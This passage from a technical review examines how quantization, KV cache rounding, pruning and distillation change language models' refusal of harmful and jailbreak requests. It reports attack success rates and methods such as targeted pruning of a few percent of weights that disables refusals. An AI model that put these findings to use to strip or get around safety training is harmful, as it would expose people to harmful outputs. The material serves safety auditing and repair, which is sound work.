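| Change in compliance at 4 bits (points) | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes were statistically significant. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, up from 18.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks. Smaller tests can be misleading. For example, Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10.0 points on a preliminary set of 200 jailbreaks, but by only 3.8 points on the 400 new prompts, and that smaller rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

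Llama's change depended on how its replies began. When Kaya forced the replies to the same jailbreaks to start with "Sure, here is", the 4-bit build complied about as often as the original. That fits the idea that rounding altered the first tokens. Qwen2.5-3B's increase was already 6.8 points with two forced tokens.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's increase is much less certain than its direction. The increase was 6.2 points by the judge model's labels and 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) by Kaya's. Replies cut off by the length limit probably explain much of the gap, since Kaya counted a reply as compliance if it had clearly begun to comply, and the judge often did not.

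Kaya's sampling of the replies explains much of the wide interval. The judge had labelled the two builds' replies differently for 101 of the 562 requests, and Kaya relabelled all of these without knowing which build wrote which reply. Only the 4-bit build's reply was harmful in 34 of these pairs, and only the original's in nine, a net increase of about 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from 50 sampled pairs that represent the remaining 461 requests. A single pair from the largest group counts as about 16 requests, or 2.8 points. Llama Guard, which Kaya used as a second judge, gave an increase of 11.0 points, so all three sets of labels show an increase.

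General loss of quality does not explain the shifts. Kaya used perplexity to measure how well each build predicted the original model's harmless replies. Perplexity was about 4% worse in Llama's default 4-bit build and 15% worse in Qwen2.5-3B's, yet Llama's behaviour changed more. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, raised Qwen2.5-3B's perplexity by about 30% but left its forced-start compliance almost unchanged.

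### Is it the size of the error or its pattern?

To find out what caused the two shifts, Kaya made copies of the original models and added an artificial error to every weight that the 4-bit build had rounded. The weight of 0.234, for example, rounds to 0.2, an error of −0.034. Reversing that error gives 0.268, halving it gives 0.217 and doubling it gives 0.166.

In other copies, Kaya kept the size of the errors but destroyed their pattern. In three of them, Kaya shuffled the errors among the weights in each group of 64. In another three, Kaya replaced the errors with Gaussian noise scaled to the same overall size in each row of the weight matrix.

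| Error in the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

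Adding the real error to copies with 16-bit weights reproduced both shifts, which confirms that the method works. Reversing the error changed the sign of both estimates. Neither reversed copy differed significantly from its original, but each differed clearly from the real build. Since a reversed error is exactly as large as the real one, size alone doesn't explain the shifts.

The rounding error seems to have pushed many decisions in a consistent direction, which noise with a mean of zero cannot do. The shuffled and Gaussian copies hardly moved on average, by +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama. They should have moved with the real build if each model simply leaned one way under any disturbance. The effect also grew almost in proportion to the real error, at 4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama.

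With Llama's error halved, perplexity rose by only about 0.5%, probably too little to show up in an ordinary quality check, but the model's jailbreak compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen2.5-3B. Compliance fell by 4.8 points on average in Llama's three shuffled copies, nearly half of the real drop, but rose by 2.5 in the Gaussian copies. Kaya estimates that up to a third of Llama's shift does not depend on the sign of the error. Llama's MXFP4 build also complied 16.0 points less often, even though its errors were almost unrelated to the default build's (cosine similarity was 0.07, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is no relation). Llama may therefore have a general tendency to refuse more after rounding, and six random copies are too few to rule that out.

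Other quantization methods make different errors and had different effects. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance by 4.8 points but left Llama's jailbreak compliance about the same. Q4_K_M did not significantly change compliance in either model. For Qwen2.5-3B, another build at the same 5.0 bits per weight raised compliance by 4.1 points, so Q4_K_M's larger file size does not explain its result. Two AWQ files made with different settings also contain different rounding errors, which may explain why audits of the same model disagree. Whether this caused the conflicting results for Llama-3.2-3B remains unsettled.

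### Readings of the refusal direction

If rounding error pushes decisions one way, the push might be visible along the refusal direction. Kaya reports that Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that 8-bit or AWQ quantization barely changes the direction itself, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. Kaya therefore kept the original model's direction fixed and measured how far each build's activations moved along it just before generation began.

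The first readings looked promising. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit build moved by −0.80, away from refusal, and the copy with the rounding error reversed moved by +0.13. Halving the original rounding error reduced the 4-bit build's movement to −0.36, and doubling it increased the movement to −2.16. In Llama, the 4-bit build moved slightly towards refusal and the reversed copy moved the other way, as expected.

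But the readings did not reliably show which builds behaved differently. They moved by −0.61 in Qwen2.5-3B's MXFP4 build and by −0.66 in one of the Gaussian copies, but neither became more compliant. In the free start, the default 4-bit build's reading moved by −1.42, but its compliance did not change significantly. Llama's doubled error produced the largest change in behaviour, but the model refused more even though its activations moved away from refusal.

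The correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 across 15 versions of Qwen2.5-3B, which was not significant, and −0.54 across 14 versions of Llama, which was barely significant. The correlations may not be stronger because an average reading includes many requests with large margins, which never flip. Quantization also changes the layers after the point of measurement, so the same activations can produce a different reply. Kaya's analysis is correlational, so it can't show which explanation is right.

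The experiment covers only three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, from two developers, and the main tests ran at temperature 0. Kaya tried the full set of artificial errors only in the two cases where a shift had appeared. The judge was itself a 4-bit model, and Kaya was the only human labeller. The results show that specific errors can change refusal in models this small, but not how often they do in general.

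### Errors in the KV cache

Weights are rounded once, before the model reaches the device, while other methods save time or memory by approximating activations as the model runs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, tested seven of these methods on ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate rose from 0.19% to 69.23% with almost no loss of usefulness. Harmful prompts formed clusters in the models' activations, and approximation errors moved them into regions normally occupied by harmless prompts. Errors in the first few layers weakened safety the most.

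KV cache quantization belongs to this family. The cached keys determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, and the values hold the information it takes from them. Xu and colleagues rounded the cache in eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and left the weights at 16 bits. The table shows the share of each model's original refusals that turned into compliance after rounding, measured on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench.

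| Model | 8-bit cache (%) | 4-bit (%) | 3-bit (%) | 2-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.2 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 80.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 | 15.2 | 17.1 | 80.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 93.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3 | 5.4 | 20.1 | 83.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6 | 4.8 | 43.7 | 98.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0 | 3.7 | 51.6 | 85.5 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 58.1 |
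| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 98.4 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 50.0 |

The bit width at which refusal breaks down varies widely between models. Qwen-2.5-7B had already lost five of 18 refusals at 6 bits, on a smaller test set, while Gemma-2-9B was almost unaffected until 2 bits. Larger models tended to keep refusing at lower bit widths, but the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost nearly all of its refusals at 2 bits.

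These figures count only lost refusals, so they can exaggerate the net change. Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals at 4 bits but gained about 44 new ones, so its overall refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. Noise near the threshold would produce this pattern. But zero-mean noise can flip at most half of a set of refusals on average, so it cannot by itself explain the collapses of 80% or more. The same limit applies to the Gaussian formula, which Xu and colleagues also use to explain sudden collapses.

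In the worst cases, the model had broken down more generally. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It complied with most harmful AdvBench requests but refused 97.2% of the harmless questions in XSTest (a test of over-refusal), up from 4.8%.

Perplexity did not reliably indicate whether a model had lost refusals. It would have been a clear sign in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it jumped from 6.5 to 1,803 at 6 bits. But Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often at 3 bits, even though its perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31.0. Yi-1.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 91.9% to 74.6% at 3 bits, with a 26% rise in perplexity. Xu and colleagues highlight Mistral-7B as a silent failure because its perplexity rose by only 3% at 4 bits, but it is a weak example because its net change in refusals was small.

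Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the small number of dimensions that refusal uses. If these dimensions carry only 1% of the average signal per dimension but receive the same noise as the rest, their signal-to-noise ratio is 100 times lower than average. Xu and colleagues estimate that it is 100 to 1,000 times lower, but this estimate depends on an assumed strength of the refusal signal, which they chose to fit the observed gap.

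### Outlier channels

Each number in a key or value belongs to a channel, one of the vector's dimensions. In most models, a few outlier channels take much larger values than the rest. If all channels share one scale, the outliers set the step between levels:

step = range / (2ᵇ − 1)

where b is the number of bits. Suppose the largest channel runs from −14 to 16, a range of 30. At 4 bits there are 15 gaps, so the step is 30 / 15 = 2, and the levels are −14, −12 and so on up to 16. Now take a channel that runs from −0.5 to 0.5, a range of 1, and suppose it holds 0.4 for harmful requests and −0.4 for harmless ones. Both values round to 0, and the difference disappears.

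Giving the small channel its own scale would restore the difference. Its step would be 1/15, or about 0.067, and rounding would move each value by at most about 0.033. But a separate scale for every channel takes extra memory, so quantization software often shares one scale across several channels.

Xu and colleagues tested the effects of rounding keys and values separately. In nearly all the models that lost enough refusals to compare the two, rounding the keys caused most of the loss. Phi-3.5-mini was the exception at 4 bits. In Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, rounding only the keys turned 92.2% of the refusals into compliance, while rounding only the values turned 0.6%.

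Refusal-direction measurements suggest the same conclusion, but the evidence is limited. In the most sensitive layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, the component of the cache error along the refusal direction was 8.2 times as large as in Mistral-7B. However, Qwen's total error was 4.5 times as large, which accounts for much of the difference. With only two models compared, the measurement could fail to predict behaviour here, as it did in Kaya's experiment.

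### A diagnostic and a repair

Xu and colleagues turned this explanation into a test that takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time, using at least 50 prompts, and record how many refusals each layer costs.
2. Count the layers that cost more than 10% or 20% of refusals when rounded alone.
3. In the most sensitive layer, compare a shared scale with a separate scale for each channel.
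4. Choose a repair from the results, either finer scales, 16-bit storage for the sensitive layers, or both.

The third step produces a score called per-channel reduction (PCR):

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale)

Rounding Mistral-7B's most sensitive layer with a shared scale eliminated 34.2% of refusals, while using separate scales eliminated 7.9%, so PCR is 1 − 7.9/34.2, or about 77%. A high score suggests that outliers made the shared scale too coarse for smaller channels that matter for refusal. A low score would suggest that refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, which already have about as fine a scale as they can get.

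The predicted reduction in the refusal channels' mean squared rounding error is 1 minus the average of R_c²/R², where R_c is the range of each refusal channel and R is the largest range. In the example with ranges of 1 and 30, the reduction is 1 − 1/900, or 99.9%. If the refusal channel had a range of 27 instead of 1, the reduction would be only 19%.

The repairs worked well in several models, at very different costs:

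| Model and cache | Repair | Extra cache memory | Refusals lost before (%) | Refusals lost after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4-bit | First two layers at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2-bit | One scale per 64 channels | About 3% | 91.8 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3-bit | One scale per 64 channels | About 3% | 51.6 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 3-bit | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8 | 6.9 |
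| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | One scale per 64 channels | About 3% | 15.2 | 7.3 |

The choice of repair matters, because using one scale per 64 channels barely helped Qwen-2.5-7B, which still lost 88.2% of its refusals. Rounding only its first layer to 3 bits removed more than two thirds of its refusals on the smaller test set. In all 465 cases where 4-bit rounding turned a refusal into compliance, the reply differed from the original at the first token. In Mistral-7B, where many layers contribute, only 8% of such replies differed at the first token, and most diverged between the second and the tenth.

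*The Channel Geometry of Refusal* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou) places models on a spectrum from concentrated to distributed refusal, and attributes a model's position to post-training rather than architecture. That would help explain why similar-looking models fail at such different bit widths. However, the released models it compares also differ in other ways, so a proper test would require training one network in several ways.

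The diagnostic is better at suggesting a type of repair than at predicting how well that repair will work. DeepSeek-7B scored 87.5%, but KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale, prevented only 22.1% of the model's lost refusals at 2 bits. The score can also be unstable. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 20 prompts for Mistral-7B, the middle 90% of results ran from 0% to 100%. They advise using more prompts when the range is too wide to choose a repair.

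None of the eleven models scored below 30%, the band in which refusal is supposed to depend on the outliers, so that part of the theory has no clear example. Qwen-2.5-7B comes closest in behaviour, though it scored 54.5%. Rotating its cache to spread out the outliers, much as SpinQuant does with weights, raised its losses at 2 bits from 80.2% to 92.4%. The same rotation cut Gemma-2-9B's losses from 91.7% to zero.

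The number of bits does not fully predict how many refusals a model loses, even at 8 bits. In simulated 8-bit tests, which rounded to evenly spaced levels, all eleven models kept nearly all of their refusals. But when Xu and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM with FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, it lost 7.1% of its refusals in one variant and 30.3% in another, compared with 0.2% in the simulation.

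## Does pruning remove refusal?

Pruning can remove much of a model's refusal behaviour, but the effect depends on which parts are deleted. In a November 2026 test, cutting a few layers from each of four small chat models lowered their refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. Other researchers have made a model refuse more by deleting carefully chosen weights. There is less evidence on pruning than on quantization, because few audits of ordinary pruning count refusals, and those that do cover only a handful of models.

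### How pruning methods choose weights

Quantization changes nearly every weight a little, while pruning deletes some weights and often leaves the rest as they were. The simplest rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the smallest weights. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, pointed out that a small weight can have a large effect if its input is large. Their method, Wanda, gives each weight the score

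S = |W| × ‖X‖

where |W| is the size of the weight and ‖X‖ is the overall size of its input across a sample of text (the square root of the sum of its squared values).

Suppose a neuron has two weights, 0.2 and 0.5, and one must be removed. In the sample text, the first weight's input has a size of 10 and the second's has a size of 1. Magnitude pruning would delete the first weight because it is smaller. Wanda multiplies each weight by the size of its input, which gives scores of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so it deletes the second weight.

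Wanda groups weights that feed the same output, compares weights only within each group, and deletes the same share from every group. Sun and colleagues used 128 passages of web text as the sample and did no retraining. Removing half of Llama-2-7B's weights with Wanda lowered its average accuracy on seven general tests from 59.7% to 56.2%, while removing half by magnitude pruning lowered it to 51.1%.

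Wanda is normally unstructured, so it leaves scattered zeros that save few resources on a phone or laptop. It can also follow a stricter 2:4 pattern, which deletes two of every four neighbouring weights so that Nvidia's graphics chips can run the model faster. Several refusal studies use Wanda rather than structured pruning, so they are indirect evidence about the pruned models that people would run on a device.

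### What the sample text leaves out

A score based on general text can undervalue weights that matter mainly for refusal. Suppose the second input in the example grows from 1 to 10 when the prompt is a harmful request. If Wanda used only such requests, that input's weight would score 0.5 × 10 = 5 and be kept. Ordinary web text contains few harmful requests, so Wanda deletes the weight, and perplexity on similar text would hardly change. Adding a few harmful requests to the sample would not prevent this, because they would have to make up about 15% of the text before the 0.5 weight scored higher than the 0.2 weight.

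Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compared two kinds of sample text for pruning with Wanda in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They deleted half the weights of two Llama chat models, using either general instructions with the safety-related ones filtered out or harmful requests followed by refusals. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests, with and without an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimized to break refusals). The table shows attack success rates, measured by keyword matching.

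| Model | Version | Plain requests (%) | With suffix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Original | 16 | 9 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusal sample | 17 | 13 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, general sample | 17 | 24 |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude pruning, no sample | 60 | 35 |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 1 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusal sample | 1 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, general sample | 4 | 13 |

Pruning with the general sample barely increased the success rate of plain requests, but it made attacks with a suffix succeed more often. Using the refusal sample prevented most of that increase, as expected from the scoring argument. However, the refusal sample and the test requests came from the same dataset, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of request.

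Chhabra and Khalili attribute the losses to a shift in the refusal direction, which pruning moved much further than quantization did. Their measurements fit this explanation poorly. In both models, the refusal sample moved the direction further than the general sample did, yet the versions made with it resisted attacks better.

Changing what a pruning method is designed to preserve can also help. To reduce social bias, *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) changed the objective of SparseGPT, a method that adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Models pruned with the new version also gave fewer unsafe replies to harmful requests in every model family tested.

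### Removing layers from small models

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, tested layer removal, a kind of pruning that does make a model smaller on a phone. They took four chat models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters and removed the layers that changed their inputs least. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B lost two of 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B lost four of 24, and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost seven of 28. The examples used to pick the layers included harmful requests, but all four models still refused fewer unsafe prompts after pruning.

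These cuts did so much other damage that an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The models kept at most 5% of their original score for calling software tools and at most 7% for mathematics. Some of the replies that weren't counted as refusals may also have been broken text, because Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by key phrase and did not judge whether the remaining replies were harmful.

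Developers usually retrain a pruned model briefly, a step called healing, and this can restore its usefulness without restoring its refusals. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and healing on a mixture that included safety examples, it again refused nearly all the unsafe prompts, along with 59% of the harmless ones. When the mixture contained no safety examples, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. The two healed versions were about equally good at mathematics and tool calls, so tests of those skills would not have revealed the difference. A single safety score that averaged the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered would not have revealed it either, because both versions scored about 0.7.

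### Other audits of ordinary pruning

Two audits of larger models suggest that pruning does more harm than 4-bit quantization. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that refusal behaviour in models that read both images and text changed abruptly when Wanda pruning increased from 30% to 50% of the weights. 4-bit quantization preserved coherent refusals better.

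*Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but not refusal. Qwen2.5-7B's overall score fell from 55.2% to 52.0% after Wanda pruning removed two of every four weights, but only to 54.8% with 4-bit AWQ quantization.

Researchers know even less about pruned mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Deleting experts saves a lot of memory, but if developers score them on general text, an expert that matters mainly for harmful requests could look dispensable, like the weight in the Wanda example.

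Published work on expert pruning mostly measures quality. *REAP the Experts* (2025) found that deleting the least-used experts badly damaged quality at 50% compression, and that choosing experts by their activations as well as their use worked better. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applied that second method to Qwen3-30B. Removing 25% of the experts did almost no harm outside text generation, but removing 50% lowered the score for writing email templates by 25 points. *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts* (2026) notes that most earlier pruning studies include no safety tests. In its own tests, scores for bias, truthfulness and moral reasoning stayed broadly stable after pruning, but a model can do well on all three and still comply with a harmful request.

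### Pruning for each request

A device can also skip different parts of the model for each request, as Apple's 20-billion-parameter phone model in effect does. One such method, Probe Pruning, runs a small part of the input a few layers ahead to estimate which channels matter for that input, then skips the others. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety check to this method. If the early activations are more similar to those of known harmful prompts than to those of harmless ones, the model keeps the channels that were most active on the harmful prompts.

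With 30% of its channels removed, Llama-2-7B refused 32% of WildJailbreak prompts under random removal, 38% under ordinary Probe Pruning, and 57% under Probe Pruning with the added check. Relative to ordinary Probe Pruning, the check raised the refusal rate by 13% in Gemma-3-12B and apparently by 37% in Qwen2.5-14B.

Patel and colleagues treat the unpruned model's decisions as correct by definition and do not report its refusal rate. Their results therefore show that the check helps, but do not show how many refusals pruning removed. The paper's text and table also give different error rates for Llama, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

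### Where refusal sits in the weights

Researchers also prune chosen weights to see which ones a behaviour depends on. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2's chat models that mattered for refusals but little for ordinary tasks. Deleting fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from about zero to over 90%. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which proposes training that spreads refusal over more neurons, cites later work with similar figures of 1–5%.

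This also reduced the model's general ability. Its average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%, compared with about 38% for guessing. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights most important for refusal without sparing those that ordinary tasks needed, accuracy fell to about 35%. Refusal and general ability therefore share many weights, and only part of what refusal depends on can be removed separately.

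Wei and colleagues chose the 3% of weights they removed for their role in refusal, so their result does not predict what ordinary pruning will do. When Chhabra and Khalili used the pruning method Wanda to delete half of Llama-2-7B's weights, the model complied with direct harmful requests about as often as before.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, took the opposite approach. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training and counted how many refusals returned. Their first tests used sets of up to 30 harmful requests. A larger follow-up on one pair of models used 100 requests that only the safety-trained model had refused. In the follow-up, copying the weights of the MLP layers, which process each token separately, restored 61 refusals. Copying the attention weights, which combine information from different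 tokens, restored eight. Part of this gap may exist because the MLP layers in these models hold several times as many weights.

Zong and colleagues then copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, always adding the group that restored the most refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six of their original searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. The evidence that refusal is concentrated there is weaker than it sounds:

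- On the 100 requests, layers 8–11 alone restored only 13 refusals.
- Copying all the weights in the first half of the network, which includes those layers, restored 24, while the second half restored 44.
- In the other pair of models, layers 8–11 restored at most two refusals out of 30.

The groups also interacted, since six of the seven together restored 64 refusals but all seven restored 61. Copying all the MLP weights also brought back refusals on 33 of 100 harmless requests.

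*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* provides evidence that refusal does not depend on a small set of components. In a model with half its weights already pruned, the coherent refusal rate was 32.5% after removing 30 components identified as critical for safety, and 32.6% after removing random components instead. A component can strongly influence refusal in one experiment and still be replaceable in another, so protecting a short list of layers during pruning may not preserve refusals.

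### Pruning that makes models refuse more

Pruning can also reduce unsafe replies if it removes weights that help produce them. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) removed about 3% of Mistral-7B's weights, chosen because they were more active in unsafe replies than in safe ones. Unsafe replies fell from 22.8% to 1.17%. But the model also refused 46.0% of harmless requests, up from 22.7%, and its general usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. In two larger Mistral models, unsafe replies fell to about 4%, and refusals of harmless requests rose by about 8 percentage points.

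The gain depended on where Si and colleagues pruned the network. When they spread the same 3% evenly across it, 11.2% of replies were still unsafe and the usefulness score fell sharply to 2.70.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) needed to remove far fewer weights: 0.0005–0.001%, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful replies to jailbreaks fell sharply. The model kept most of its general abilities, but it followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about financial advice. Extra refusals cannot explain the whole drop in harmful replies, because when they also disabled refusal, the pruned model often produced incoherent text instead of a usable harmful answer.

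This separation between harmful replies and general ability appeared mainly in models with safety training, which suggests that safety training changes how a model produces harmful answers as well as whether it refuses. A chat model may have one small set of weights that supports refusal and another that supports harmful answers, and ordinary pruning could damage either.

That might explain why light pruning sometimes helps. Wei and colleagues found that deleting the weights least relevant to refusal slightly improved resistance to some attacks. Promptfoo's *Pruning Boosts LLM Safety* (2024) summarizes a study of three older chat models in which deleting 10–20% of the weights with Wanda could increase resistance to jailbreaks, while deleting more could reduce it. The effect depended on how strong the model's initial safety training was.

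Deleting the weights that produce harmful answers does not delete the underlying knowledge. Orgad and colleagues' pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain their risks, and fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) instead trains a mixture-of-experts model so that hazardous knowledge collects in particular experts, which the developer can then remove.

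## Do distilled models inherit their teacher's safety training?

Distilled models do not reliably inherit their teacher's refusals. A quantized or pruned model starts from safety-trained weights, but a student has its own weights and learns from the teacher only through training examples. If those examples contain no harmful requests, they do not show the student what to refuse. Training on harmless examples can even weaken refusals the student already had. Yet the teacher's harmless answers can pass on its other traits, including any tendency to accept harm to people.

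The problem is most serious for students that, unlike Llama 3.2, get no safety training after distillation.

### What the student learns from

A teacher can supply three kinds of training signal:

- Text. The student learns to imitate the teacher's replies, which a developer can collect from any model that answers questions over a network.
- Probabilities. The student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which usually requires access to the teacher's weights.
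- Scores. The student writes its own reply, and the teacher scores each token by how probable the teacher would have made it. Researchers call this on-policy distillation.

*Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) explains why developers use on-policy distillation despite the extra computation it requires. A student trained on another model's text learns to continue that text, but when it is used it has to continue its own.

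Developers often combine ordinary training on a text with matching the teacher's probabilities. The software then minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − α) · L_CE + α · L_KD

L_CE = −log q(y)

L_KD = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

Here y is the next token in the training text, and q(y) is the probability the student assigns to it. The cross-entropy L_CE is small when the student predicts the text well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence L_KD compares the teacher's probability p with the student's probability q for every token v in the vocabulary, and is zero when the two models agree exactly. The weight α balances the two losses.

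Suppose the training data includes a harmful request. For the first word of the reply, the teacher gives a 95% probability to "I", the start of "I can't", and 5% to "Sure", while the student gives 60% and 40%. The KL loss is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.60) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.40), or about 0.33, and training reduces it by making the student more likely to say "I". If the request is for a pancake recipe, the two models may already give the same probabilities, in which case the loss is zero. Training only on harmless requests like this never penalizes the student for answering a harmful one. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes the general risk that a student can match its teacher's outputs on the training data without fully acquiring the behaviour that made them reliable.

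Training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, because the model uses many of the same weights to refuse and to answer. The correct replies in harmless data nearly always start answering immediately, so training can make the opening words of an answer more probable after any request, including a harmful one. The loss on this data does not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

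### Training on harmless instructions

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) measured this damage in three teacher–student pairs from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters and the students 2 to 3 billion. Every student had been through safety training before distillation, which used about 11,400 harmless instructions with reference answers and an α of 0.5.

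Budathoki and colleagues trained each student in two formats. One used the model's chat template, and the other presented the same content as plain text under the labels "Instruction" and "Response". They then tested all the students with the chat template, which an app would normally use.

Gemma-2-2B changed the most. Its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, rose from 16.0% to 51.4% after training with the chat template, but only to 19.2% after training on plain text. Qwen2.5-3B's rate on another test, HarmBench, rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the chat template and barely changed with plain text. Results also depended on the test, and no distilled student's rate exceeded 6% on the plain harmful requests in AdvBench.

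Training with the chat template also made the students more useful. It raised Gemma's average score for overlap with reference answers from 22.4 to 30.2, while training with plain text raised it to 23.6. A developer who looked only at that score would choose the chat-template version, which had lost more of its refusals.

Gemma's loss of safety did not depend on distillation. When Budathoki and colleagues trained it on the same chat-formatted answers without a teacher, its SORRY-Bench rate rose to 53.2%, slightly higher than with one. The teacher's contribution is uncertain for Llama-3.2-3B. Its HarmBench rate rose from 12.2% to 22.5% without a teacher and to 39.8% with one, but to only about 26.5% when the distillation used either of two other versions of the KL loss.

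It is also unclear how often the teachers themselves refused. The paper introduces them as ordinary chat models but later labels them as fine-tuned, and their usefulness scores are more consistent with fine-tuning. In a separate test, fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B on these instructions with the chat template raised its compliance rate on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the Gemma teacher had the same training, it would have refused less often and had fewer refusals to pass on.

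### Whose template matters?

During distillation, the student and the teacher can receive the same training example in different formats. Budathoki and colleagues tested all four format combinations on two of the pairs. The table shows attack success rates.

| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench (%) | Gemma, HarmBench (%) | Llama, SORRY-Bench (%) | Llama, HarmBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
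| Before distillation | | 16.0 | 11.6 | 26.7 | 12.2 |
| Plain | Plain | 19.2 | 14.3 | 27.4 | 29.8 |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9 | 12.5 | 26.4 | 11.4 |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3 | 12.8 | 28.3 | 13.4 |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4 | 19.6 | 30.9 | 39.8 |

Budathoki and colleagues describe matched chat templates as the primary source of the damage, but they also conclude that the student's template is the main cause. Their figures fit the first explanation much better. Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate rose by 35.3 points when both the teacher and the student used the chat template, but by 2.3 when only the student did and 0.9 when only the teacher did. If the student's template were the main cause, most of the damage should appear whenever the student uses the chat template, whatever the teacher uses.

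A mismatch in which only the student used the chat template seems to have protected the students, for unclear reasons. Half of the student's loss was still ordinary training on chat-formatted answers, which had raised Gemma's rate to 53.2% without a teacher. Matching a teacher that read plain text must have offset this somehow. Perhaps the mismatched students learned less. Usefulness scores would help to settle that, but Budathoki and colleagues give none for these students.

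The Llama row for two plain formats is also odd and may be an outlier, since its HarmBench rate of 29.8% fell to about 12.5% under either of the other KL losses. The chat template's effect is more robust, since chat-trained students had higher attack success rates than plain-trained ones in every comparison that used those other losses.

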